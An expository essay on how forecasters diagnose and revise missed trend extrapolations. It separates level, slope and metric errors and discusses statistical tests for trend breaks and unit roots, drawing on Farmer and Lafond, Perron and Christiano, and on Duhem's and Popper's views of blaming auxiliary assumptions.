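# Level errors and slope errors: how forecasters revise trend extrapolations that miss

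## What a trend forecast asserts and where it can fail

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown or shrunk and assumes that the rate will continue. Demographers have applied this method to populations, economists to output and productivity, and engineers to the cost and performance of machines. The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. More recently, forecasters have extrapolated measures of what AI systems can do.

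Trend forecasts often miss, and the miss alone seldom shows why. Each forecast depends on a starting value, an estimated growth rate and a method of measurement. Any of these can be wrong, so a forecaster who believes in the trend can nearly always revise one of them and keep the belief. Often that is the right response, since an error in the starting value is not evidence against the growth rate. But a forecaster can make the same revisions when the trend never existed, and it is hard to tell which revisions correct the forecast and which only protect the belief in the trend.

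### Level, slope and metric

Growth by a constant percentage gives a curve that gets ever steeper on ordinary graph paper. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it gives a straight line, and the forecast extends that line:

log y = a + b·h

Here y is the quantity. The forecast origin is the date from which the forecaster extends the trend, and the horizon h is the time from the origin to the date forecast. The level is the value of y at a given date, and a is the logarithm of the level at the origin. The slope b is the growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, one unit on the vertical axis is one doubling and the doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of 1/12 per month means a doubling every 12 months. With natural logarithms, the doubling time is 0.69/b.

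Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied this equation to the historical costs of dozens of technologies. Costs mostly fall, so most slopes are negative and give halving times instead of doubling times. For transistors, they estimated a slope of −0.50 per year in natural logarithms, so the cost halved about every 1.4 years. For solar panels, they estimated −0.10, so the cost halved about every seven years.

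A forecaster can set the level at the latest reading, at the height of a line fitted through all the past readings, or somewhere in between. Holt's linear method, a standard procedure that the Economics Network sets out, uses a value in between. Its level is a smoothed estimate of where the series stands, its slope is a smoothed estimate of the change per period, and its forecast is the level plus the slope times the horizon. Both estimates change with every new reading. If a reading exceeds the one-step forecast by e, the equations raise the level by αe and the slope by αβe, where α and β are smoothing weights between 0 and 1. With fixed weights, the method splits every forecast error between level and slope in the same proportion, whatever its cause.

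The metric is the definition and measuring procedure that turn the quantity of interest into a number. Farmer and Lafond describe the search for "invariant units" as a problem throughout technology forecasting. Electricity is one of the easy cases, because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any year. Even so, making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, and the price per kilowatt-hour does not show what the extra money bought. Television sets are a hard case, because their quality has risen so much that a series of prices per set compares rather different goods.

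### The parts of an error

Suppose that the quantity really follows a line with level a and slope b, plus some noise, while the forecaster worked with the estimates â and b̂. Suppose also that the instrument reads too high or too low by some ratio, whose logarithm is m₀ at the origin and mₕ at horizon h. The forecaster assumes that the instrument will go on reading as it did at the origin. Subtracting the forecast from the later reading, all in logarithms, leaves

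error at horizon h = (a − â) + h·(b − b̂) + (mₕ − m₀) + noise

A level error has the same size at every horizon, while a slope error grows in proportion to the horizon. A constant bias in the metric has no effect, because a scale that always reads 5% light still gives the right growth rate. Only a change in the bias causes an error. A bad reading on the starting date alone therefore counts as a level error, because the instrument works properly afterwards, whereas an instrument that goes wrong later causes a metric error.

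Farmer and Lafond use a shorter version of the formula. They start each forecast from the last recorded cost and treat that cost as exact, so only the slope error and the noise remain. The noise accumulates because they model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's shock permanently shifts the series. In the older practice of fitting a line against time, a shock affects only its own year.

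Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, distinguish seven sources of forecast error, including shifts in averages or trends after the forecast origin, faulty data (especially at the origin), errors in estimating the model from past data, and unpredictable shocks. They care most about whether a source's errors average out to zero. In their account, estimation errors and shocks mainly widen the scatter of forecast errors, while unanticipated shifts are the main cause of systematic forecast failure.

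That holds across many forecasts, but it is less reassuring for someone with only one, because a misestimated slope pushes every later error in the same direction. The effect can also be large. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error at horizon h, accumulated shocks contribute in proportion to h and the uncertain slope in proportion to h²/m, where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The slope's contribution is larger once the horizon exceeds m, which was five in most of their tests.

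### One miss, several explanations

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and a forecaster expects it to double every 12 months, reaching 400 after 24 months. At month 24 it is 283, which is one and a half doublings instead of the two forecast. The error is minus half a doubling, meaning the quantity is below the forecast by a factor of about 1.41.

The starting value may have been wrong. If the quantity really stood at 71 and the figure of 100 was a fluke or a preliminary estimate, two doublings lead to 283 and the growth rate was right. This happens routinely with economic statistics, because agencies publish early estimates and revise them later. Clements and Hendry show that when a forecaster fits a model to fully revised data but starts the forecast from a first estimate, the forecasts are generally displaced, just as if the quantity itself had shifted, unless the revisions average zero.

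Perhaps the growth rate was wrong. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every 16 months doubles one and a half times in 24 months, which again gives 283. Or perhaps the quantity did reach 400, but the instrument changed after the forecast and now reads 29% low.

All three explanations fit exactly, and so does any number of mixtures, such as a start at 84 with a doubling time of 13.7 months. This is because a single miss gives only one equation, and the formula has several unknowns.

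The miss may also be due to chance alone. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly shocks to the cost of transistors have a standard deviation of 0.24 in natural logarithms, about a third of a doubling. If the shocks are independent, their sum over two years has a standard deviation of 0.49 doublings. A shortfall of half a doubling in two years is therefore ordinary for a quantity this erratic.

A worse possibility for the forecaster is that no stable trend exists. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond report that the record is compatible with a random walk without drift. Anyone who measured growth over one good stretch of such a series would still get a slope and a doubling time. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and set aside 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because they could not statistically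 distinguish their improvement from zero. They used the full records to make that selection, but a forecaster at the origin has only the record up to that point and cannot know which group a technology will end up in.

### Errors and breaks

A forecast can have the wrong level or slope because the forecaster misjudged something that was already so at the origin, or because the world changed afterwards. A level error is a wrong value for the level at the origin, and a slope error is a wrong estimate of a growth rate that did not change. A level shift is a lasting jump in the quantity after the origin, with the growth rate unchanged, and a slope break is a change in the growth rate after the origin. Any of these four can produce the reading of 283.

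| Explanation | A history that ends in a reading of 283 at month 24 |
|---|---|
| Level error | 71 at the start, doubling every 12 months |
| Level shift | 100 at the start, doubling every 12 months, except for one fall from 141 to 100 in month 6 |
| Slope error | 100 at the start, doubling every 16 months throughout |
| Slope break | 100 at the start, doubling every 12 months for the first year and every 24 months from then on |
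| Change of metric | 100 at the start, a true value of 400 at month 24, an instrument that now reads 29% low |

The difference matters for judging the forecaster. Better checks at the origin might have caught an existing error, and Clements and Hendry think that rigorous testing ought to reveal unmodelled shifts in the past data, but no check at the origin can rule out a later shift. Jennifer Castle and David Hendry describe a slope break of this sort in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* Productivity growth in the United Kingdom slowed after the 2007–09 financial crisis, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, kept projecting the pre-2008 rate long after it had stopped holding. That rate described the years before the crisis reasonably well, so the mistake was continuing to use it.

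Statisticians use different equations for a level shift and a change in slope, and they often choose between them for reasons other than the data. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) fits a line whose slope changes at an unknown date, with the two pieces forced to meet there. It rules out a level shift before any fitting, on the ground that a sudden jump in the gas's concentration would be physically unrealistic.

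*Changepoint Detection* (2021), on the long temperature record for central England, includes a model with one slope throughout and jumps in the level, because a new instrument may add an artificial jump without altering the long-term trend. A real shift in level and a change in how temperature is measured therefore have the same equation, and a forecaster can tell them apart only by knowing about the instruments. Under this model, the full record shows a single jump, in 1988. Models that let the slope differ between periods scored better on two measures that weigh fit against complexity, so the evidence favoured changing slopes.

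A trend need not be a straight line, with or without breaks; it can curve smoothly. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of such curves, a standard comparison of broken lines with a single line will almost certainly report a break if given enough data. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) argues that most series that wander are steady fluctuations around a straight trend, once the analyst has allowed for seasons and an appropriate number of breaks. The slope of each piece is then the average growth rate of its period, which is useful for describing the past. The freedom to add breaks is dangerous for forecasting, because with enough of them almost any history can be described as a straight trend that changed now and then, and that description gives little indication of when the next change will come.

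### Labels depend on the variable

A slope break in a quantity is a level shift in its growth rate. Plotted as a monthly growth rate, the slope break in the table stays at 1/12 of a doubling for a year, then drops to 1/24 and remains there. The level shift in the table, plotted the same way, is one month of very low growth followed by a return to the normal rate. Two forecasters can therefore agree about an event even if one calls it a slope break and the other calls it a shift in the mean growth rate.

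The economic term "location shift" is easy to misread because its meaning varies. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) defines it as a change in the level to which a series reverts. Clements and Hendry also apply it to changes in the parameters of linear trends. They point out that whether a break occurs depends partly on the model. If a model includes a term that switches on at the right date, which is easy to add after the event, its coefficients stay constant through the change and there is no break.

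A forecaster who has just read 283 can revise the forecast in several ways. Re-basing restarts it from the latest observed level and keeps the old growth rate. Intercept correction adds the recent forecast error to the next forecasts so that they start on track. If the trend is a straight line and one error is carried over in full, both methods forecast 566 for month 36 instead of 800. Both treat the miss as an error in level. A forecaster who thinks the slope was wrong would lengthen the doubling time instead, and one who thinks the metric was wrong would adjust the readings.

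A forecaster who blames the starting figure or the instrument gives up what philosophers of science call an auxiliary hypothesis, an additional assumption that a theory needs to yield a testable prediction. Revising the doubling time comes closer to changing the theory itself, but it too can leave the belief in steady exponential growth intact. Philosophers call a change ad hoc if it saves the theory but has no new testable consequences, or none that are borne out. The forecaster cannot tell from the number 283 whether any of these repairs is ad hoc without further evidence, such as a corrected figure for the starting date, a dated change of instrument, or more readings. More readings can help because, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry argue in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, a run of ever larger errors on the same side signals that the trend has shifted.

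## How later observations separate a wrong level from a wrong slope

The reading of 283 at month 24 has several possible explanations, which later readings can narrow down. The original forecast for month 48 is 1,600. A quantity that started at 71 and doubles every 12 months would be at 1,131 by then, while one that started at 100 and doubles every 16 months would be at 800. These two paths were equal at month 24 but differ by a factor of 1.41 at month 48.

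### Errors plotted against the horizon

The general test is to leave one forecast unrevised and plot its errors in logarithms against the horizon. A constant error suggests that the level was wrong, and a growing error suggests that the slope was. The table gives the errors, in doublings, for the five histories that led to 283, assuming the instrument changed in month 18.

| Explanation | Month 3 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 48 | Reading at month 48 |
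|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level error | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1,131 |
| Level shift in month 6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1,131 |
| Slope error | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 800 |
| Slope break after month 12 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 566 |
| Change of metric in month 18 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1,131 |

Without noise, two errors are enough to solve for both unknowns, provided that nothing changed after the origin. Writing e₂₄ and e₄₈ for the errors at the two dates,

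slope error per month = (e₄₈ − e₂₄)/24

level error = 2e₂₄ − e₄₈

For example, a reading of 951 at month 48 is an error of −0.75. The formulas then split the original miss equally between level and slope and give the earlier mixed history, with a start at 84 and a doubling time of 13.7 months.

The same formulas give misleading results if something did change after the origin. The slope break in the table leads to 566, from which the formulas give a starting value of 141 and a doubling time of 24 months. That history fits both readings, and only a reading from before the break would reveal the mistake. A level shift and a change of metric also look the same on the plot.

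A forecaster can also hide a wrong slope by re-basing, which means restarting the forecast from the latest reading. Suppose the quantity doubles every 16 months and the forecaster restarts from 283 at month 24, still expecting a doubling every 12 months. The new forecast for month 48 is 1,131, the reading is 800, and the error is again half a doubling. Every two-year forecast made this way misses by half a doubling, so a chart of the errors by date looks flat. The chart shows the error growing only if all the forecasts start from the same date.

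### Readings that scatter around a line

Real readings are noisy. Suppose each one departs from a fixed line by an independent amount with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 doublings, so that a typical reading is off by a factor of about 1.2. The difference between two such readings then has a standard deviation of 0.35 doublings. Between months 24 and 48, the level explanation predicts no change in the error and the slope explanation predicts a change of 0.5 doublings. That is only 1.4 standard deviations, so two readings are too few to tell the explanations apart.

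With more readings, the forecaster can fit a line to the errors by least squares. The precision of its slope depends on how widely the dates are spread. The variance of the estimated slope is σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average. *Prior-Informed Neural Network Initialization* (2026), a machine-learning paper, works out S for n equally spaced dates numbered 1 to n. The squares of the dates add up to n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, and subtracting n times the square of the average date, (n + 1)/2, leaves n(n² − 1)/12. Hence

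standard error of the slope = σ√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

per interval between readings. For large n the standard error shrinks as n to the power 3/2, faster than the familiar square root, because each new reading also lies further from the middle of the record.

In the example, the errors have a slope of zero if the level was wrong and −1/48 of a doubling per month if the growth rate was wrong. For that difference to equal two standard errors with n monthly readings, n(n² − 1) must be at least 6,912, which requires 20 readings. Ten quarterly readings would also be enough, but they span 27 months instead of 19, and four yearly readings span three years. The slope's precision doesn't depend on when the readings start, so a forecaster who kept every monthly reading from month 1 could tell the two errors apart by month 20, before the miss at month 24. A forecaster who started at month 24 would have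 to wait until month 43.

Two standard errors is a lenient threshold, because the estimate of a real difference that size will fall below it about half the time. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, asked for a 90% chance of detection, which requires a real difference of 3.3 standard errors. That raises the number of monthly readings needed from 20 to 27.

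They worked on environmental records, in which neighbouring readings tend to fall on the same side of the trend. An unusually warm month often follows another, and a run of them looks like a trend. When the scatter is as large as one year's worth of the trend, as in the example, their table gives a requirement of 2.2 years of monthly data if the noise is independent, 3.0 years if the correlation between successive months is 0.5, and 4.0 years if it is 0.8. The correlation is itself hard to estimate from a short record. For an ozone trend of 0.3% per year at Tateno, Weatherhead and colleagues calculated a requirement of about 14 years, but estimating the correlation from only two years of data would leave a 95% interval of 9 to 20 years.

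Lengthening a record makes the slope estimate much more precise than sampling more often does. *Parametric study of E. coli incidence* (2021), on water quality at 135 sites in New Zealand, gives the slope's standard error as √12·σ/√(T³n) for a record of T years with n samples a year. Doubling the length of the record therefore reduces the error as much as sampling eight times as often. Some sites were improving fast enough to gain about a grade in ten years. Detecting that trend within five years would take weekly samples, even by the very weak standard of a single standard error.

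All this takes longer if the quantity or the instrument may have jumped at a known date. The forecaster then has to estimate the jump as well as the slope, and either can be mistaken for the other. Weatherhead and colleagues found that such a level shift can lengthen the wait by 50% or more. If the noise is independent and the jump falls in the middle of the record, for example, the forecaster has two half-length records with a common slope. Each contributes an eighth of the original S, so together they contribute a quarter. To make up the loss, the record must be longer by a factor of the cube root of four, or about 59%.

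### Shocks that accumulate

The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond use has no fixed line for the readings to return to:

log yₜ = log yₜ₋₁ + b + uₜ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shock u, not the scatter around a line as before. The errors of an unrevised forecast drift away from zero even if the slope was exactly right.

The size of the drift follows in three steps. The forecaster estimates b as the average of the last m yearly changes. That average equals the true slope plus the average of m past shocks, so its variance is σ²/m. At horizon h the forecast multiplies the mistake in the slope by h, which contributes h²σ²/m to the variance of the error. Meanwhile h new shocks arrive and contribute hσ². The new shocks are independent of the old ones, so the two contributions add up:

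variance of the forecast error = σ²(h + h²/m)

The level and slope terms are equal when the horizon, h, equals the number of past changes, m. With five past changes and a horizon of 20 years, the level shocks contribute 20 units and the slope contributes 80. With 16 past changes and the same horizon, the level shocks still contribute 20 units, but the slope contributes only 25.

This weakens the test of errors against horizon. When the horizon doubles, a pure level error stays the same and a pure slope error doubles, while the typical error from accumulated shocks grows by a factor of 1.41. An analyst with thousands of forecasts could measure that factor, but a single forecast gives only one path, and a random walk can stay on one side of its expected course for years. If the quantity in the example were as erratic as the cost of transistors, with yearly shocks of about 0.35 doublings, and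 the forecaster had estimated the slope from five yearly changes, the forecast for month 48 would have a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, so the reading of 800, one doubling below the forecast, would not be unusual.

The new estimate of the slope improves slowly, with a standard error of σ/√k after k further years. The forecaster needs nearly eight years to separate a doubling every 12 months from one every 16 months by two standard errors, and about 21 years for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Monthly readings do not shorten these times, because the intermediate values cancel when the forecaster averages the changes, so the estimate depends only on the first and last readings. Under independent noise, the same monthly readings separated the two slopes in less than two years.

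A forecaster has to know, or assume, how long shocks last before treating a widening gap as evidence about the slope. The duration of shocks also matters for the next forecast. If the readings scatter around a line, most of a surprise will be gone by the next reading, but if they follow a random walk, the latest value is the best starting point.

### The formula tested on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond checked the variance formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from past dates using only the data available then. For each of their 53 improving technologies and every possible starting year, they estimated the slope from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record. This yielded 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 with horizons of up to 20 years. To pool errors from technologies as different as transistors and Japanese beer, they divided each error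 by the technology's own volatility, also estimated from the five changes. A volatility estimate from so few changes is imprecise, and allowing for that doubles the expected squared error.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to h + h²/m, as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted at every horizon. With independent shocks, the formula gave about half the average squared error that Farmer and Lafond observed. They accounted for the difference by letting each year's shock carry over into the next, and a carry-over of 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly all horizons. Under that assumption, a shock that raises costs by 1% this year ends up raising them permanently by about 1.6%.

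The value of 0.63 deserves some suspicion because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors. Estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed their statistical test. Part of the carry-over may come from the data, because many figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes resemble each other. Farmer and Lafond think the true value probably varies between technologies, but their series are too short to show it. The forecasts also overlap heavily, so the 6,391 errors amount to far fewer independent tests. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating thousands of artificial data sets with the same lengths and overlaps.

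Farmer and Lafond's experiment with longer records bears more directly on the slope. Forecast errors fell as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as one would expect if each technology had a constant slope. If growth rates had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some of the series contain clear breaks, which Farmer and Lafond left in, but these were not frequent or large enough to cancel the benefit of more data. For most of these technologies, a forecaster who discarded the old slope after every miss would have done worse than one who averaged the new data with the old.

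The test found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond 11 years there is some evidence of bias, with progress slightly slower than forecast, but those data come from fewer technologies.

When a forecast misses, forecasters sometimes suspect that they should have measured progress against something other than calendar time, not that they had the wrong slope. Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond test, ties cost to calendar time, whereas Wright's law ties it to cumulative production. Under Wright's law, a slump in production would delay progress without breaking the relationship. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of both laws on the same technologies and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Switching from calendar time to cumulative production would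 therefore have corrected few of the misses.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) found that experts did worse than either law. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, against costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained the observed costs more often. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is hard to justify given the experts' record.

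But Meng and colleagues also found that every method, models included, underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, the opposite of the long-horizon bias in Farmer and Lafond's data. The sample is small, with six technologies checked in a single year, and anything that made energy equipment cheap in 2019 would affect every comparison. The direction does agree with the finding in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy-economy models have overestimated the costs of renewable energy. Such a widely shared bias could arise because the forecast slopes were too shallow or because the actual slopes steepened later, and one year of cost data cannot distinguish the two.

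Experts may still help estimate a slope when there is no record to measure. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need, then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

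### Lasting shocks or a broken trend

Macroeconomists argued over the same two noise models under other names. A series is trend-stationary if it fluctuates around a fixed line and difference-stationary if its shocks have permanent effects, as in a random walk. A difference-stationary series has a "unit root": the coefficient that carries a deviation into the next period is one, so the deviation never fully fades. Economists used to fit a line to a series and call the deviations from it the business cycle. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested 14 economic series and found support for a unit root in many of them. If they were right, most surprises in output shift its level permanently, and output should not be expected to return to its old trend after a recession.

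A year of data after a surprise would hardly distinguish a fixed-trend model from a difference-stationary one, though their long-run forecasts differ. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, fitted both to quarterly US gross national product from 1948 to 1987. In the fixed-trend model, a one-unit surprise raises the forecasts for the next four quarters by 1.3, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3 units, and the effect then fades to zero. In the difference-stationary model, it raises them by 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6 units, and the effect stays at 1.6 permanently.

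Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, explain why no finite record can settle in general whether a series is trend-stationary or has a unit root. An analyst can always add a random walk to a trend-stationary process and make it too small to notice in the available data. The result has a unit root but behaves almost identically. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, reexamined Nelson and Plosser's series and found that the two fitted models often describe very different economies, even though the tests cannot distinguish them.

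As with slopes, a long span of data helps more than frequent readings. Campbell and Perron recommend yearly data over a long period rather than a larger number of monthly readings over a short one. They acknowledge that a longer record is more likely to contain a major change in the trend, and that such a change biases the test towards finding a unit root.

Suppose a series fluctuates around a line that drops once. An analyst who fits a single unbroken line will find the series above it for years and then below it for years. Deviations that last so long look like permanent shocks. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests can fail to reject a unit root in such a series however much data the analyst collects. He argued that this bias explained most of Nelson and Plosser's result.

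His remedy was to put the break into the trend. Let T be the date of the break and D a variable that is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards. The trend then takes one of three forms:

| Kind of break | Trend at time t | Errors of a forecast made before the break |
|---|---|---|
| Level | a + b·t + c·D | One step, then a constant gap |
| Slope | a + b·t + d·(t − T)·D | No gap at T, then a steadily widening one |
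| Level and slope | a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D | A step, then a gap that widens or narrows |

The coefficient c is the size of the jump, and d is the change in the growth rate. In the simplest version of the test, the analyst subtracts the fitted trend and checks whether the deviations tend to return to zero by regressing each period's change in the deviation on the previous period's deviation. A coefficient of zero indicates a unit root, and a clearly negative one indicates a return to the trend. To judge whether the coefficient is clearly negative, the analyst needs a separate table of critical values, because the usual ones do not apply and the right ones depend on which terms the trend includes.

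In Nelson and Plosser's data, Perron modeled the 1929 crash as a single fall in the level of the trend, and could then reject the unit root for 11 of the 14 series. For postwar quarterly output, he modeled the 1973 oil shock as a fall in the trend's slope, and again rejected the unit root. If he was right, the effects of all shocks to the American economy faded except those two. A forecaster who accepted this would keep the old trend line after an ordinary recession, draw a lower parallel line after 1929, and draw a flatter one after 1973.

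### Break dates chosen after looking

Perron said that his conclusion holds if one treats the 1929 crash and the post-1973 slowdown as events from outside the process that generates ordinary fluctuations. His method also takes the break dates as given, and what happened in 1929 and 1973 was well known by the 1980s.

Christiano, responding to earlier versions of Perron's work, measured how much this foreknowledge matters. He generated 1,000 artificial histories from each of the two models he had fitted to postwar output, neither of which contains a break. In every history he tested for a break in level or slope at each of 154 dates and kept the date with the strongest result. At the textbook threshold, which should produce a false alarm 5% of the time, the test found a break in 98% of the trend-stationary histories and in practically all of the others.

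Some of the false alarms arose because the textbook threshold is too low for a sample of this kind, even when the date is fixed in advance. After correcting for that, false alarms still occurred in about two-thirds or more of the histories. When Christiano searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, the rate was still around 20%.

The actual data showed the strongest sign of a break in the first quarter of 1950. If someone had chosen that quarter before looking at the data, a result as strong would arise by chance only 0.5% of the time under the trend-stationary model. When Christiano corrected for the search for a break date, the figure rose above 40%. For the second quarter of 1973, it was 16% without the correction and between 40% and 75% with it, depending on the model and on whether the search covered the oil-shock years or the whole decade. He also recalculated Perron's test for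 postwar output. Perron could reject the unit root at the 10% level, but with the correction he could have rejected it only at levels between 15% and 30%, or slightly above.

These results undermine the evidence for a break in 1973 but don't show that there was none. The strictest correction assumes that the researcher searched every date for the strongest result, and Christiano concedes that it probably makes real breaks hard to detect. His simulations cover only postwar output, and he leaves open whether Perron's findings for the other series, including those with a break in 1929, would hold up under the same analysis.

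Statisticians responded by building the search for the break date into the test. *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock* (1990) and *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* provide critical values for a break at an unknown date. Some of these tests allow for a break only in the trend-stationary model, so they can misclassify a random walk whose drift changed as a series that returns to a broken trend.

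The running example has the same problem on a small scale. A slope break after month 12 fits the reading of 283, but so does a break after month 18 with no growth from then on, or a break at any date in between with a suitable growth rate. A forecaster who picks the date that fits best has already used part of the evidence to pick it. A date from outside the series, such as the month a factory closed, is better but not entirely safe. Christiano points out that a researcher may honestly examine only a few dates, yet have got the idea for them from a colleague who had looked at all of them.

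## When blaming an assumption instead of the theory is legitimate

Forecasters seldom have enough readings for the statistical tests, so they must decide what to blame while several explanations still fit. Scientists face the same decision when an experiment contradicts a theory, and philosophers have argued about it for more than a century.

### From a failed prediction to a false assumption

Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, gave the classic account in the early 1900s. Duhem was a French physicist, and his argument has three steps:

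1. A physicist cannot derive an observable result from a theory alone. The derivation also needs auxiliary hypotheses, such as assumptions about how the instruments work.
2. If the theory and the auxiliaries together imply a result, and the result does not occur, at least one of them is false.
3. The failed experiment gives no indication of which one. It refutes the conjunction of theory and auxiliaries, and the theory itself may still be true.

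In one of Duhem's examples, Otto Wiener tested Franz Neumann's hypothesis that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. If Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should have produced a certain pattern of light and dark bands. Wiener did not find it and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who used the average potential energy instead, in effect changing the metric, could keep Neumann's hypothesis.

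In a trend forecast, the theory is the claim that some lasting cause makes the quantity grow at a steady percentage rate. The auxiliary assumptions concern the level at the origin, the value of the slope, the metric and the noise. In the running example, unless chance explains the gap between the forecast and the reading of 283, the theory or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

The value of the slope counts as an auxiliary assumption because a cause can be real even if the forecaster misjudged its strength. But what belongs to the theory depends partly on how the forecaster states it. Moore's law includes a doubling time of two years, so a lasting doubling time of three years would refute it, but not the looser idea that chips improve exponentially.

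The looser idea is much harder to refute, because a forecaster who may choose the level, the slope and any breaks after the fact can fit it to almost any readings. Duhem described a similar case in chemistry, where the law of multiple proportions requires certain ratios between masses to be ratios of whole numbers. Measurements always have some error, so a chemist who allows large enough whole numbers can always find some that fit. Duhem concluded that experiments cannot test such a law in isolation, but that it can still be rejected along with the wider theory built on it.

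Duhem held that a failed prediction does not prove a theory false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further. As Laudan describes his view in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may", because some change elsewhere can always reconcile it with the result. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Adolf Grünbaum and others were wrong to read this stronger claim into Duhem, because it does not follow from Duhem's argument.

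Suppose an auditor has checked the starting figure and the instrument, and a long run of readings fits no constant growth rate. Duhem's argument does not guarantee that the forecaster has any acceptable excuse left. On Quine's view, the forecaster could still doubt the audit, and then the evidence for the audit. This is logically possible, but each step means rejecting something better supported than the trend.

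Duhem relied on what he called good sense to decide where the blame lay, while later philosophers have tried to divide it by probability. He thought a physicist could lack good sense either by overturning a well-built theory when a slight correction would do or by propping up a tottering one with "continual repairs". Jean-Baptiste Biot kept adding corrections to the theory that light consists of particles, and gave it up only after Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water. Duhem says Biot could still have held out without violating logic, but that doing so would have lacked good sense.

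Duhem also reports a stricter rule from the physiologist Claude Bernard. An experimenter who sees an unexpected movement may not attribute it to a secondary cause unless a separate experiment has given evidence of that cause. Duhem doubted that physicists could keep theory out of the laboratory as Bernard wanted, since even reading an instrument requires theory. A forecaster can still follow the rule about secondary causes by looking for evidence, apart from the miss itself, that the starting figure was wrong.

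### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law and blamed the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

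Le Verrier later found a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the orbit, and he calculated that it was moving 38 arcseconds per century faster than he could explain. Later calculations put the excess at 43. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but no one could confirm the reported sightings. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaced Newton's law and needed no extra planet.

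Le Verrier made the same kind of revision for Neptune and Vulcan, for the same reason and in defence of the same theory. Both proposals could be tested, and Vulcan was arguably the more reasonable guess when he made it, because the discovery of Neptune had already shown that the method could work. The two proposals differed in the result of the search, so a revision cannot be judged by its form alone.

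Even a successful revision can contain mistakes. Adams and Le Verrier began their calculations by using Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, to estimate the unknown planet's distance from the Sun. Douglas and Magnus (2013) note in *State of the field* that Neptune turned out to be far from where Bode's law would put it. Its discovery confirmed that Uranus had an unknown neighbour, but not the distance the two men had assumed.

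### Changes that add or remove content

Karl Popper thought a scientific theory must forbid some possible observations, and he wanted scientists to avoid changes that make a theory less testable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he defined an ad hoc hypothesis as one that is introduced to explain a particular difficulty and can't be tested independently.

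Suppose a forecaster responds to the reading of 283 by saying that the quantity doubles every 12 to 24 months. Apart from noise, the original forecast for month 48 was 1,600, but the new one is anything from 400 to 1,600, which makes it less testable. A forecaster who instead says that the true starting value was 71 predicts 1,131 at month 48 and implies that the records for the starting date contain an error, which others can look for.

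Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper, thought Popper's standards would condemn too much good science. For example, if the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, and they were right not to abandon the theory in the meantime. Lakatos also defended the astronomers who kept Newton's theory even though Mercury's orbit did not match its predictions.

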